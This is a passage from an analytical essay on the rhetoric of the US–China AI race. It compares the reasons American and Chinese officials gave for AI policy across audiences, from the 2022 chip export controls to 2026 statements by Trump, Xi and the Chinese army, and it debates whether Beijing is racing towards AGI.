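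The two justifications would lead to different policies if Beijing could show convincingly that its civilian computing was separate from its army's. The October reasons would then be much weaker, apart from the concern about human rights. Sullivan's would still apply in full, because a Chinese company that used advanced chips only to design medicines would still be narrowing America's lead.

The details of the rule don't show which justification mattered more. The controls on advanced chips applied to buyers in China generally, which fits both the wish for a large lead and Kot's explanation that officials had stopped trusting the distinction between civilian and military buyers. Factories in China that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below needed licences for American equipment. Chinese-owned factories faced a "presumption of denial", while the department promised to judge those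 owned by multinationals case by case. Officials could have drawn that distinction because they wanted to hold back Chinese industry, feared that the Communist Party could give orders to Chinese companies, or wanted to spare companies from allied countries.

### Strategic surprise

On 24 October 2024, President Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, warned agencies that the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" unless it moved with "responsible speed". He said leadership in AI would help national security by making new applications possible, "unlocking economic growth", and "avoiding strategic surprise". The memorandum also committed the government to protecting human rights and building international rules for AI. Its classified annex deals partly with adversaries' use of AI, so the public text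 is an incomplete record of the administration's reasons.

Sullivan presented the memorandum the same day to officers at the National Defense University. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan (2024) told them that the American lead was "not guaranteed" and that rivals might put AI to military use faster. Even with the best models, he said, the United States could "lose because we didn't put it on the field". He added that some experts he had met expected exponential growth within the decade while others thought progress would soon level off, and that he felt he had to prepare for both.

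This uncertainty is different from the fear of a hidden Chinese programme. A rival can surprise the United States because it has kept a breakthrough secret, or because a widely known approach works far better than expected. Inspectors could help with the first problem but not the second. A government worried about the second might speed up even if it knew everything Chinese laboratories knew.

The speech also shows how Sullivan fitted the policy to his listeners. In the memorandum, Biden presented safeguards largely as a protection for rights, privacy and safety. Sullivan mentioned those aims too, but he told the officers that safeguards would make them faster, much as safety standards had allowed early trains to run at higher speeds. He may have believed both arguments. An official who wanted safeguards for ethical reasons would still have chosen the argument about speed for an audience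 that was afraid of being slow.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

The following month the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved. Leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies would receive multiyear contracts, and the defence secretary would give the necessary equipment a "DX" rating, which gives it national priority.

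The recommendation contains no evidence that China was racing for AGI. In the report's introduction, the commissioners write that China wants to displace the United States as the leading power, but they mention AI only in a list of industries that Beijing subsidises. A freelance journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for the proposal "threadbare".

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, later said in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that he had told his colleagues to assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. This fear of hidden progress is unusual because it doesn't depend on any report about China. It is also hard to allay, since officials who assume that the agencies may miss a Chinese breakthrough can take little comfort when the agencies find none. The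 missile gap began with a similar assumption, but pictures of the launch sites eventually corrected it. Kuiken did not say what evidence would persuade him that the United States could slow down.

When Axios asked about the danger that people might lose control of AGI, he gave a different reason, saying he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". That explains why he would prefer an American AGI to a Chinese one, but not why people would be able to control an American one. His fellow commissioner Randall Schriver, asked by Axios about DeepSeek just after its new model had startled Washington, called the timing "really quite helpful" while the administration was considering tighter export controls. Schriver may have found the news alarming as well as useful.

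### Dominance becomes the declared aim

The Trump administration published its AI strategy in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". In the opening statement of The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump called it a "national security imperative" to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Biden's officials had spoken of leadership and had not made dominance their slogan, although Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead was already close to it in substance. Trump appealed to fear to justify dominance, saying that competitors were racing to exploit the same technologies.

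Other officials gave a mixture of reasons. In statements quoted in Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*, Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the country had to win to remain "the leading economic and military power", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke of prosperity and security. The U.S. Department of Commerce also promises "human flourishing" on its *Artificial Intelligence* page. The appeal to values changed most between Biden and Trump. Biden had warned about democratic norms and human rights around the world, while Trump issued an order against "woke AI" in the federal government on the day the plan came out.

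The administration's own definition of winning, given on the website for The White House's *AI Action Plan*, is having "the largest AI ecosystem". The country that has it will set global standards and collect the economic and security benefits, according to the website. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, took this idea furthest when defending the sale of some Nvidia chips to China. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), he wanted to sell enough for Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology, whereas Sullivan had wanted to keep advanced chips from them.

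American officials had thus used the language of a race for at least three different contests:

- Kuiken wanted the United States to be the first to build AGI.
- Sullivan told the officers that the country had to be the fastest to put AI to military use.
- The Trump White House wanted the world to run on American chips and models.

The fear of an unseen rival applies mainly to the first contest, and partly to the second. A laboratory could hide a breakthrough and an army a new weapon, but a country can hardly take over the world AI market in secret. An official who worries mostly about market share may use the same words as Kuiken without sharing his fear.

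Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* went further and called the race "a convenient fiction that marshals money and minds". The article makes a fair case that nobody has defined the finish line. If so, the race is a poor guide for policy, but the officials could still be sincere, since people can fear losing a contest they have never defined.

### September 2026

In September 2026, politicians were using the race with China mainly to answer calls for restraint. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for slower development, and a group of Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess so that Congress could pass safeguards. Johnson replied that losing the race to China would be "a threat to every single American". Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a "sick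 conspiracy" that pleased only China, and added, as CBS News reported, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Five years earlier, Schmidt and Work had used Chinese competition to argue for government spending, whereas Johnson used it to argue against hasty regulation. A sincere fear of China could lead to either policy but does not require either. An official who feared losing might also want strict security rules, for example, to stop China from stealing American models. When politicians use the same threat to justify policies they already favour, it accounts for less of their position than they suggest.

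American officials have expressed confidence as well as alarm. In recordings that Brookings played in June 2026, Trump said "We are leading China by a lot" and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially". They could still be afraid if they think a large lead could disappear quickly. But if they believe the lead is large and safe, the warning that a few safeguards would lose the race probably doesn't motivate them. Bessent's argument that the lead is the best defence against Chinese models fits both readings. It treats the lead itself as a safety measure, so no lead would be large enough to make racing unnecessary.

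### Which reasons for which audience

The table sorts the main texts by the people they had to persuade. "Minor" means that a reason appears but the argument depends little on it.

| Speaker and date | Main audience | Fear | Dominance | Prosperity | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Work, 2021 | Congress and the President | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Sullivan, September 2022 | Technology-policy specialists | Strong | Strong | Strong | Minor |
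| Bureau of Industry and Security, October 2022 | Exporters and allied governments | Strong | Absent | Absent | Strong |
| Biden, October 2024 | Federal agencies | Strong | Minor | Minor | Strong |
| Sullivan, October 2024 | Military officers | Strong | Strong | Minor | Minor |
| The White House, July 2025 | The public and industry | Strong | Strong | Strong | Minor |
| Johnson, Cruz and Trump, September 2026 | Voters | Strong | Strong | Absent | Absent |

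Sorting these statements involves judgement, and another reader might call Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead a form of fear, or count Cruz's preference for American robots as an appeal to values. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the audience from the effects of the date and the administration. Appeals to values became less common after January 2025, for instance, but both the president and the audiences had changed.

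The most useful comparison is between September and October 2022, because the administration and the rival were the same and only three weeks had passed. Officials spoke to American specialists about the largest possible lead, and to exporters and allies about weapons and repression. They did not mention prosperity when they announced a rule that would cost American companies sales. Fear is the only reason that is strong in every row. It may be the motive that officials of both parties share, or just the argument that no American audience rejects.

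### What officials say in private, or afterwards

Private remarks can be better evidence, because the speaker has fewer people to please. One example is Kuiken's advice to the other commissioners, which he later recounted to a news site. It matches the commission's public line, which counts slightly in favour of his sincerity. But he recounted it while the commission was promoting the proposal in Congress, so he had reason to remember a good argument. He was also trying to persuade when he first gave the advice, since the other commissioners had votes. The commission only advises Congress, and the people who decide policy may not share his fear.

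Edelman, the former Obama official who called the race a rationalization, said on the Brookings podcast that he had been "in these rooms" when national security officials despaired that the country relied on foreign equipment for its 5G mobile networks. This suggests that officials were really worried about falling behind in technology before the present excitement about AI, although that worry was about dependence on equipment that everybody could see. Edelman's remark about rationalization deserves less weight as testimony than his 5G account, because he was judging a later administration from outside.

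After leaving office in 2025, Sullivan argued in Foreign Affairs that Washington needed "a clear definition of success". He also wrote that American policy had long assumed that China was running the same race a few steps behind, and that the lead would last. His call for a definition is striking because he had announced a policy of seeking the largest possible lead, a goal with no defined end point. He may have been admitting that the government acted on its fear before deciding what would relieve it, or he may equally have been criticizing his successors. In either case, he has a reputation to protect as a former adviser.

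Background briefings, in which officials speak to journalists anonymously, fall between public and private speech. The officials escape personal blame, but they choose what to disclose and usually want to influence the story. An account deserves more trust when it embarrasses the speaker, when people with opposing interests agree on it, or when somebody wrote it down before the outcome was known.

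The National Security Commission left more of this kind of record than most official bodies. It released over 2,500 pages in response to freedom-of-information requests and posted more than 700 pages of drafts. A researcher could use these pages to check when each reason entered the text, and whether the commissioners added the appeal to values late, to broaden support. But the members knew that outsiders would read much of what they wrote.

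### Counting the frames

In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles from a seven-year period to measure how people talk about AI. The number of articles that framed AI as a competition was rising, but their share of all articles about AI was falling because total coverage was growing faster. A follow-up in 2021 compared the competition frame with three others: killer robots, an economic gold rush, and a world without work. Both studies measured published articles and predate the chip rules and ChatGPT, so they are now mainly useful as history and as a warning against quoting raw counts.

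For their qualitative study *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, He and Heeks searched two academic databases for the phrase "AI cold war", read 62 relevant publications that had appeared by 2024, and added policy documents from government agencies, commissions and think tanks. They traced the phrase to an October 2018 article in the magazine Wired. They attribute the narrative mainly to *securitisation*, the presentation of an issue as a threat so serious that it justifies exceptional measures. Critics in the literature reply that the narrative exaggerates Chinese capabilities and serves technology companies and defence contractors, though some accept that part of the rhetoric reflects real belief.

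Their search could not show how common the frame is among officials, because it selected works that used the phrase and there were too many policy documents to sample systematically. A better study would take every AI speech by a fixed group of officials and record the audience as well as the reasons given. It would also need to allow several labels for one passage. Trump's statement in the Action Plan mentions racing competitors, new industries and dominance within a few lines, and a researcher who allowed only one label could classify it as fear, prosperity or ambition.

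Even a perfect count of officials' arguments would mainly show which ones they expect to persuade people. Those expectations are informative, because politicians have strong incentives to learn which arguments move their listeners. What officials say can also give them a new motive. A president who has told voters that whoever wins AI wins everything will find it politically difficult to sign an agreement that looks like a draw, even if he began with no fear of China.

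Johnson's words cannot show whether he would have supported the safeguards if China had no AI industry. The best clue would be his record on technologies in which China is not a serious competitor. If he opposes new rules for those just as firmly, the race with China probably did not decide his position on AI. If he usually accepts such rules and made an exception for AI, his stated reason would be much more believable.

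## What Chinese leaders and official texts say

Chinese leaders need officials to act on what they say about AI, though they do not need it to win elections. When Xi Jinping uses a new phrase, ministries work it into their plans and provincial governors look for projects that fit. Official texts therefore contain instructions as well as justifications, so anyone looking for motives in them first has to work out who was being told to do what.

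### How to read a party document

The weight of a Chinese statement on AI depends mostly on the rank of whoever made it. Xi Jinping's words to the Politburo, the party's two dozen or so top leaders, count for more than almost anything else. The Politburo regularly holds "study sessions", at which experts lecture and Xi gives instructions. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns these into national plans, and ministries and local governments then issue their own versions. Local governments have a reason to sound ambitious because they compete for central money and approval.

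Party newspapers and journals rank below leaders' statements, but they can be the best guide to what those statements meant because, as ChinaTalk notes, party media follow a big policy announcement with articles that clarify it. Foreign readers can also read too much into such articles. Introvigne (2026), in *"Magnifica Humanitas" and Xi Jinping's Thought on AI*, holds that a long theoretical essay in Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School, is "always a signal" of the party's line. The essay he discusses argued that AI could help China build an "autonomous knowledge system". Its author, Zhang Donggang, is the party secretary of a university that would help to build that system, so he may have been promoting his institution as well as announcing a line.

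What officials say also depends on their audience. In June 2026 the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning told journalists that AI should not become "an arena of confrontation", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). In November the army's newspaper told its readers that they had no choice but to strive to be first. The second statement is not necessarily more candid than the first, because the army also uses its newspaper to influence readers, in this case to get them to train harder.

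Chinese officials repeat some phrases for years. When US Vice President JD Vance warned other countries against AI partnerships with "authoritarian regimes", China's Foreign Ministry replied that it opposed stretching the concept of national security, as the Slovak magazine Trend reported in *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu*. Xi made the same objection in a speech in July 2026. An official who repeats a standard phrase reveals little about his own views. Specialists learn more when such a phrase changes or disappears.

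Translation causes the most trouble in interpreting Chinese texts on AI. The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system such as ChatGPT that handles many kinds of task but may not do any of them as well as a skilled person. English translators have to choose between the two meanings, and the wrong choice can make a plan for chatbots read like a plan for human-level machines.

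Even a phrase without technical terms can change in translation. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China should 占领先机、赢得优势 in AI. Matthew Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, a paper for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, translates this as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" and later as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". Nothing in the Chinese corresponds to "decisive"; a plainer version would be "take the early opportunity and win an advantage". A reader looking for evidence that China seeks a decisive strategic advantage could find it in Johnson's first translation but hardly in the plainer version.

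### From the 2017 plan to AI+

In July 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT, the State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to the sceptic in a ChinaTalk article written as a debate, Beijing's priorities at the time were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation.

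In October 2018 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI. He urged scientists to venture into the field's "uncharted zones" and called AI a lever for taking the initiative in global technological competition. In the Chinese text Johnson quotes, Xi also called AI, in the same sentence, a resource for upgrading industry and raising productivity, but Johnson's English version omits this. Xi thus gave both a competitive reason and an economic one in that sentence, without ranking them.

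The April 2025 session followed the success of DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. Besides the line about winning an advantage, Xi asked for advances in basic theory and for AI hardware and software that would be "autonomous and controllable". This phrase expresses a fear that foreign suppliers could cut China off, which is understandable because the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to the whole country two and a half years earlier. The fear concerns a known dependence, unlike the fear of a secret breakthrough that Kuiken described in Washington.

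In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" opinions, which set out how to use AI across the economy. Devices, software agents and applications that use AI are to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's column *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026). These targets measure how widely China uses AI rather than how advanced its models are, so it could meet them with models a year behind the best American ones.

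Xi called AI an epochal technological change in a speech at the Central Party School, but told provincial leaders not to treat it as a race in spending and subsidies, according to the Polish technology site Telepolis in *Tego się już nie zatrzyma. Chiny mówią, że to epokowy przełom*. He was addressing officials at home, so he was probably not trying to calm Washington. But he was warning them against waste, and a leader who wanted a concentrated national push towards AGI might also tell provinces to stop building duplicate data centres.

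The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, covers many industries besides AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* highlights that the plan targets "embodied AI", meaning robots, self-driving vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world. This choice is consistent with the government wanting to upgrade the country's factories, and it would also suit a military that wants better drones.

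Two articles in Qiushi, the party's leading theoretical journal, show how officials explained the competition in 2026. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) places China in the "first tier" of AI countries and describes the present as a "critical window". *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (roughly, "Accurately grasping the frontier and competitive landscape of AI"; Yu, 2026), by the head of a government research academy, recalls Xi's view that faster development of AI is a strategic question for China. The urgency implied by a "critical window" could reflect a fear of missing an industrial revolution, a fear of losing to America, or both. Chinese accounts of technology often don't separate the two.

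### Loss of control and calls for a slowdown

In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang told an international business conference in Dalian that the world could not ignore the risks of "losing control of technology", The Standard reported in *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. He feared serious consequences if governance failed to keep pace, and he proposed better governance. He also praised AI's contribution to innovation.

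Li's phrase "losing control" covers both people no longer being able to stop a machine and governments no longer being able to manage how people use it. It therefore does not show that he expects machines to escape human control, though an American reader who follows the debate about superintelligence will probably read it that way.

Xi asked several questions about AI when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. The first, in the English version given by Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), was "When machines begin to think, how should humans coexist with them?" He then asked how to keep people secure when algorithms take part in decisions, and how poorer countries could share the benefits. Two scholars quoted his questions in Guangming Daily's *弥合数智鸿沟 推动人工智能普惠发展* (2026), an article mostly about inequality between countries, and added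 in their own words that the world should guard against AI getting out of control (失控).

In his speech, Xi also emphasized inequality between countries, warning against "new historical injustices" (Ma, *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, 2026). The conference launched a World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, and China promised developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years, according to Beijing Review's *Adapting to Change, Acting by Circumstances* (2026). Chinese leaders may believe in sharing the technology, and they may also want the votes and customers that sharing it would bring. Either way, they have an interest in presenting AI as a common good while an American president speaks of dominance.

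Beijing had to respond more directly in September. On the 12th Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development worldwide and wrote that this would require cooperation with China. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and asked Washington to keep its restrictions on chips. Two days later the Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* also quotes the remark as "threat narratives" and "malicious competition", which sounds more like standard diplomatic language than an insult. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook".

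*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) describes this as a refusal to slow down. China did refuse, but the refusal reveals less about its motives than it seems to. A greedy state can be expected to reject equal limits, but the limits Amodei proposed were unequal. His plan would have slowed both countries while the United States kept its lead and continued to withhold chips. A Chinese government that wanted only safety could have rejected that too. Lizzi Lee, a China analyst at the Asia Society, asked KPBS what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. An offer that treated both countries alike would be a much better test of those motives, but nobody has made one.

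The strongest language about a race comes from the army. In China Military Online's *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* ("Striving to be first on the track of intelligentisation", 25 November 2026), Zhang Xicheng compares preparing for AI warfare to a quiz with a compulsory question that only the first to press the buzzer may answer. He writes that a country that falls slightly behind will find it hard to overtake its rivals. He discusses drones, sensors and algorithms that direct fire, but does not mention AGI. He spends much of the article complaining about units that have new equipment but still plan by old habits, so he may invoke a rival partly to get officers to change.

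Zhang fears falling behind, much as American officials say they do, and an American colonel could agree with most of the article. It shows that at least some people in the Chinese army believe the military competition over AI is real, but not that the Politburo shares Zhang's sense of urgency about general AI.

### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Johnson argues that AGI has moved from a distant research goal to the centre of Chinese strategy. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the story of a two-country race to AGI "powerful, yet misleading", and contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with China's long-term development goals. Kyle Chan took a similar view on the Brookings podcast. Much of the dispute depends on the ambiguous term, which officials have used in very different settings:

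| When | Who used 通用人工智能 | In what connection |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council | "Mathematical models and theory" for it, in the national AI plan |
| Spring 2023 | Politburo | Developing it and building an "innovation ecosystem" around it |
| May 2023 | Beijing city government | "New paths" towards it, shared computing power, and uses from medicine to self-driving cars |
| By early 2025 | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | A funding round that also covered the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces |
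| April 2025 | Shanghai city government | Five subfields, including robots and brain-inspired AI |

Johnson's best evidence is that the term spread. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new institute for general AI, whose director aims to build agents with the core mental abilities of humans, which is AGI on almost any definition. Other cities and provinces followed with subsidies and competitions, and in 2025 Xi's April session and the AI+ opinions came within four months of each other. Johnson also points out that a government can want both the best models and their widest use, so evidence that China cares about diffusion doesn't show that it is indifferent to AGI.

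Johnson's reading of the documents is less well supported. He cites the 2017 plan's aim of AI with "strong generalization capabilities" as an early sign of the ambition. But in machine learning, generalisation means that a system works on examples that were not in its training data, as a program that recognises new faces does. He also quotes the term 通用人工智能 from the 2017 plan, then writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using it. He says the AI+ opinions "effectively designated applied AGI" as a national benchmark, but this is his interpretation of passages about agents, devices and foundation models.

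His thesis is also hard to disprove, because he argues that diffusion and AGI support each other, and almost any AI policy would fit that argument. But he does forecast more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the use of agents, as well as new national programmes built around large models. Dated targets for the capability of the best Chinese model would support him more than further targets for adoption. If several years pass without such capability targets, his thesis will look much weaker.

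The other side's best evidence is what happened after the Politburo used the term in 2023. According to ChinaTalk, a People's Daily article a couple of months later referred to the meeting and distinguished specialised AI from general-purpose AI, which it described as systems that can do several kinds of task and were still at an early stage. Under the same heading, the industry ministry planned data centres with only 1,024 processors each, very small by American standards. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the party's science commission, said that China would not join in "unrestrained international competition".

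This evidence is partly open to challenge, since Ding may have been reassuring foreigners and the People's Daily has also published support for the opposite view. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote there that the world was passing from "weak AI to strong AI" and called AI a commanding height in the competition between great powers. The 2023 article is more direct evidence of what the Politburo meant, however, because it refers to the meeting itself.

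China may concentrate on efficiency and applications because it cannot get enough chips, which is a harder problem for the diffusion view. Brookings accepts that China's approach is partly a necessity. A government that wanted AGI but lacked computing power would behave much like one that did not want it. But Brookings also reports that Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to protect Chinese chipmakers, after Washington had agreed to their sale. Beijing might well do this if it expected a contest lasting decades, but if it expected AGI within two or three years, it would probably have bought every chip it could.

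ChinaTalk concluded in early 2025 that the sceptics had the stronger case, at least on government policy. It said it would reconsider if the state or big investors concentrated resources on a radical scale while their public tone changed. Xi's April session and the AI+ opinions came later and changed the tone a little, but they did not announce a single AGI project backed by the nation's chips. A secret project of that kind would not appear in published texts, so the diffusion side can use those texts to show what Beijing tells its officials to do, but not to rule out such a project.

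Based on the texts alone, the diffusion view explains more, because it accounts for the adoption targets and the preference for robots and factories without needing a special translation of an ambiguous term. Johnson has shown that parts of the Chinese state fund work on AGI in the full sense, but not that China's leaders expect it soon or would treat a rival achieving it as the end of the contest.

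### The founders' ambitions

Several heads of Chinese AI companies talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI) like their American counterparts. ChinaTalk quotes DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, who says "Our destination is AGI", and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin, who calls it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's Eddie Wu makes the commercial argument that, because wages make up half of the world's output, AI that could do most human work would create the largest industry on earth. But Baidu's Robin Li has said that the most powerful AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there.

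Founders have their own reasons for talking this way. They need to recruit young researchers who could work in California and persuade investors who, Liang complains, want quick returns. Wu was speaking for Alibaba when he claimed that AGI is a certainty, so the claim doesn't prove what the "Party-state" now believes, though Johnson treats it as a sign of that.

The state's response to the founders is better evidence. In early 2025 Liang met Premier Li Qiang and Xi, which gave him as good a chance as any founder has had to argue for a national AGI effort. The premier's annual report that spring promoted AI+, wider use of large models, and phones and computers with built-in AI. Liang may never have asked for such an effort, but if he did, the report shows no sign that he succeeded.

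Researchers at the companies are less certain than the slogans suggest. At the AGI-Next conference in January 2026, Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, said that Chinese teams quickly reproduce and improve a method once somebody has proved it works. He thought too few people in China were willing to make very risky bets on new methods. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates his remarks. A country in that position has a reason to stay close behind the leader, whatever its companies' founders hope to achieve, but doing so depends on being able to see the leader's progress.

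Chinese companies' ambitions still matter to rival governments. If Kot is right that foreign governments distrust Chinese firms because the party could give them orders, American officials will count DeepSeek's progress as China's. The party could take over an AGI that it had never planned to build. Washington therefore has reason to worry about what China could do, even though the companies' ambitions are not evidence of the Chinese government's motives.

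### ChatGPT as a threat to the party

In *ChatGPT as a security threat*, a study of how the generative AI race began, Jinghan Zeng (2025) finds that ChatGPT alarmed Chinese leaders. They feared that China would lose ground to the United States in technology and strategy, and that the party's ideology and hold on power were at risk. They responded by regulating generative AI to keep the country stable while pushing Chinese companies to improve. DeepSeek's success in turn alarmed the Americans.

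The second fear is about the answers people get from chatbots, and it has nothing to do with the military balance. For example, a Chinese student could learn from a foreign chatbot what happened in Beijing in 1989. A security dilemma over weapons would ease if defence had the advantage or if each country could inspect the other, but neither would reduce this fear. A Chinese lead in AI would not remove it either, because a Chinese chatbot that gives answers the party objects to is also a problem for the party, perhaps a greater one.

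China's treatment of its own companies supports Zeng. Baidu showed a first version of its chatbot, Ernie, in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out. It then had to wait months for the internet regulator to finish its rules and grant a licence before it could offer Ernie to the public. Regime survival is the only motive an analyst might attribute to Beijing that explains why a government afraid of falling behind would hold back a Chinese product. But the delay was short, and Baidu could keep improving the model in the meantime, so the case shows that the party would sacrifice something to control what chatbots say, but not how much.

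In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, gave the fullest official account of this fear. He wrote that hostile use of AI could "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security", according to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). He described foreign enemies using faked videos, invented rumours and automated accounts to wage "cognitive warfare". His article appeared in a magazine run by the internet regulator, so he was writing mainly for people who police information.

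According to Mint, Chen also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as tools that could make cyberattacks cheaper, and cited the use of AI in the American and Israeli war with Iran. He warned that leading countries might monopolise technical standards and impose controls in the name of national security. His article therefore combines fear for the regime with fear of attack and fear of being shut out. Like the US Air Force in 1960, he also had an institutional interest in the threat, since he was calling for more government oversight and his ministry would probably provide some of it.

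Unemployment could threaten the party as well. Vedomosti reports that in November 2025 Chen Deli of DeepSeek said AI might eliminate most jobs within ten to twenty years and shake society to its foundations. If this happened, the party would have a reason to slow the automation that its AI+ targets encourage, because it bases much of its authority on rising living standards. Its choice between slowing automation and pursuing the targets would show more about its priorities than either document does.

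### Did American race talk change Chinese thinking?

Like Arbel and Tokson, Edemilson Paraná argues in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Beijing Review, 2026) that talk of a race can itself make both countries speed up. This is plausible, but he offers no case of a Chinese official who changed his mind because of an American speech. Beijing Review belongs to the Chinese state, which benefits if readers blame Washington.

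American talk of racing to AGI can hardly have created China's AI ambitions, because the ambitions are older. The State Council set its 2030 goal more than a year before October 2018, the month in which Xi spoke of global technological competition to the Politburo and Wired published the article that He and Heeks identify as the source of the phrase "AI cold war". The talk of AGI might have strengthened China's ambitions or directed them towards AGI, and the wording of Chinese statements did become more urgent in 2025. But by the time Xi spoke in April 2025, there had also been chip controls, ChatGPT, the American commission's call for a Manhattan Project and DeepSeek's breakthrough, and any of these could explain the change.

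The evidence that American actions had an effect is somewhat better. A podcast guest in China, quoted in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower*, says that threats to cut off chip technology only brought about a "coalescence of effort" in the Chinese supply chain. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with a Shanghai scholar, opens with a history of American pressure, from the blacklisting of Huawei, through Biden's restrictions, to reports that the second Trump administration had considered banning Chinese large models outright. Both accounts concern measures against Chinese companies, and neither gives speeches about a race as the cause. The first is also the opinion of one man, who thought the controls were stupid.

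Successful products also seem to have changed some minds. The investor Allen Zhu Xiaohu had called believers in AGI delusional, but in February 2025 he said that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it. Zeng's study likewise traces the alarm in both capitals to a product that worked. A government can tell that it is behind when a rival's chatbot overtakes its own, even if no foreign politician says so.

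American rhetoric has most clearly affected how Chinese officials and editors respond to proposals for restraint. When Amodei called for both a slower pace and a continued American lead in the same essay, the Global Times treated his call for caution as a plan for containment. This fits Leia Wang's account of Beijing's view, that proposals for a slowdown are an attempt to lock in American dominance. But the newspaper was responding in public and had a position to defend, and it might have dismissed a gentler proposal too.

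Better evidence would come from people who took part in the decisions, or from texts that the same Chinese body issued shortly before and after a major American statement, with no new controls or models in between. The commission called for a Manhattan Project in November 2024, but Washington announced new chip controls at the start of December, which left only about two weeks for such a comparison. If internal speeches from those two weeks become public and show officials citing the proposal as a reason to pursue AGI, they will be the first solid evidence that American statements persuaded China to join the race.

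## Who promoted the race argument in Washington, and what they gained

Companies, investors and researchers warned American officials about an AI race with China years before Trump published a strategy called "Winning the Race". Some of them had contracts, investments or pending regulations at stake. To find out how much those interests mattered, scholars trace who made the argument, when, to whom, and what happened afterwards. Lobbying is easier to trace than private fear because it leaves testimony, advertisements, contracts and donations.

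### Why a few groups can frighten a whole country

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder asked why great powers had so often expanded until they exhausted themselves or provoked an alliance strong enough to stop them. He argued that an aggressive policy may cost a country more than it brings in, but the cost is spread thinly over all taxpayers while the benefits go to a few groups, such as arms makers, colonial traders or a branch of the military. Those groups have more reason to organise than taxpayers do. They also tend to know more about the supposed threat than anyone who might contradict them, and they use this advantage to spread what Snyder calls myths. Typical myths are that whoever attacks first will win, or that losing one outpost will bring down all the others.

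The groups then agree to support each other's demands. Before 1914, German industrialists wanted a battle fleet and landowners wanted tariffs on grain, and each group backed the other. The fleet antagonised Britain, and the tariffs antagonised Russia. Snyder adds that people who spread a myth for advantage, or their successors, can come to believe it.

Rendall and colleagues think the technology industry's lobbying over China resembles these cases. But the theory only partly fits AI companies. A company knows better than any official how fast its own models are improving, so Congress has trouble checking a claim that AGI is two years away. The company has no special knowledge of Chinese laboratories, though, and an intelligence agency may well know more about them. The argument that the United States must hurry because China is about to reach AGI relies on both kinds of knowledge.

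### The study of the technology industry

The most detailed attempt to trace the race argument is *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu presents its case in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. She starts in 2017, when China published its national AI plan, and follows the argument through congressional testimony, newspaper advertisements, industry papers and submissions to government. She finds that technology companies and investors used the argument to seek military contracts, resist regulation and influence chip export rules.

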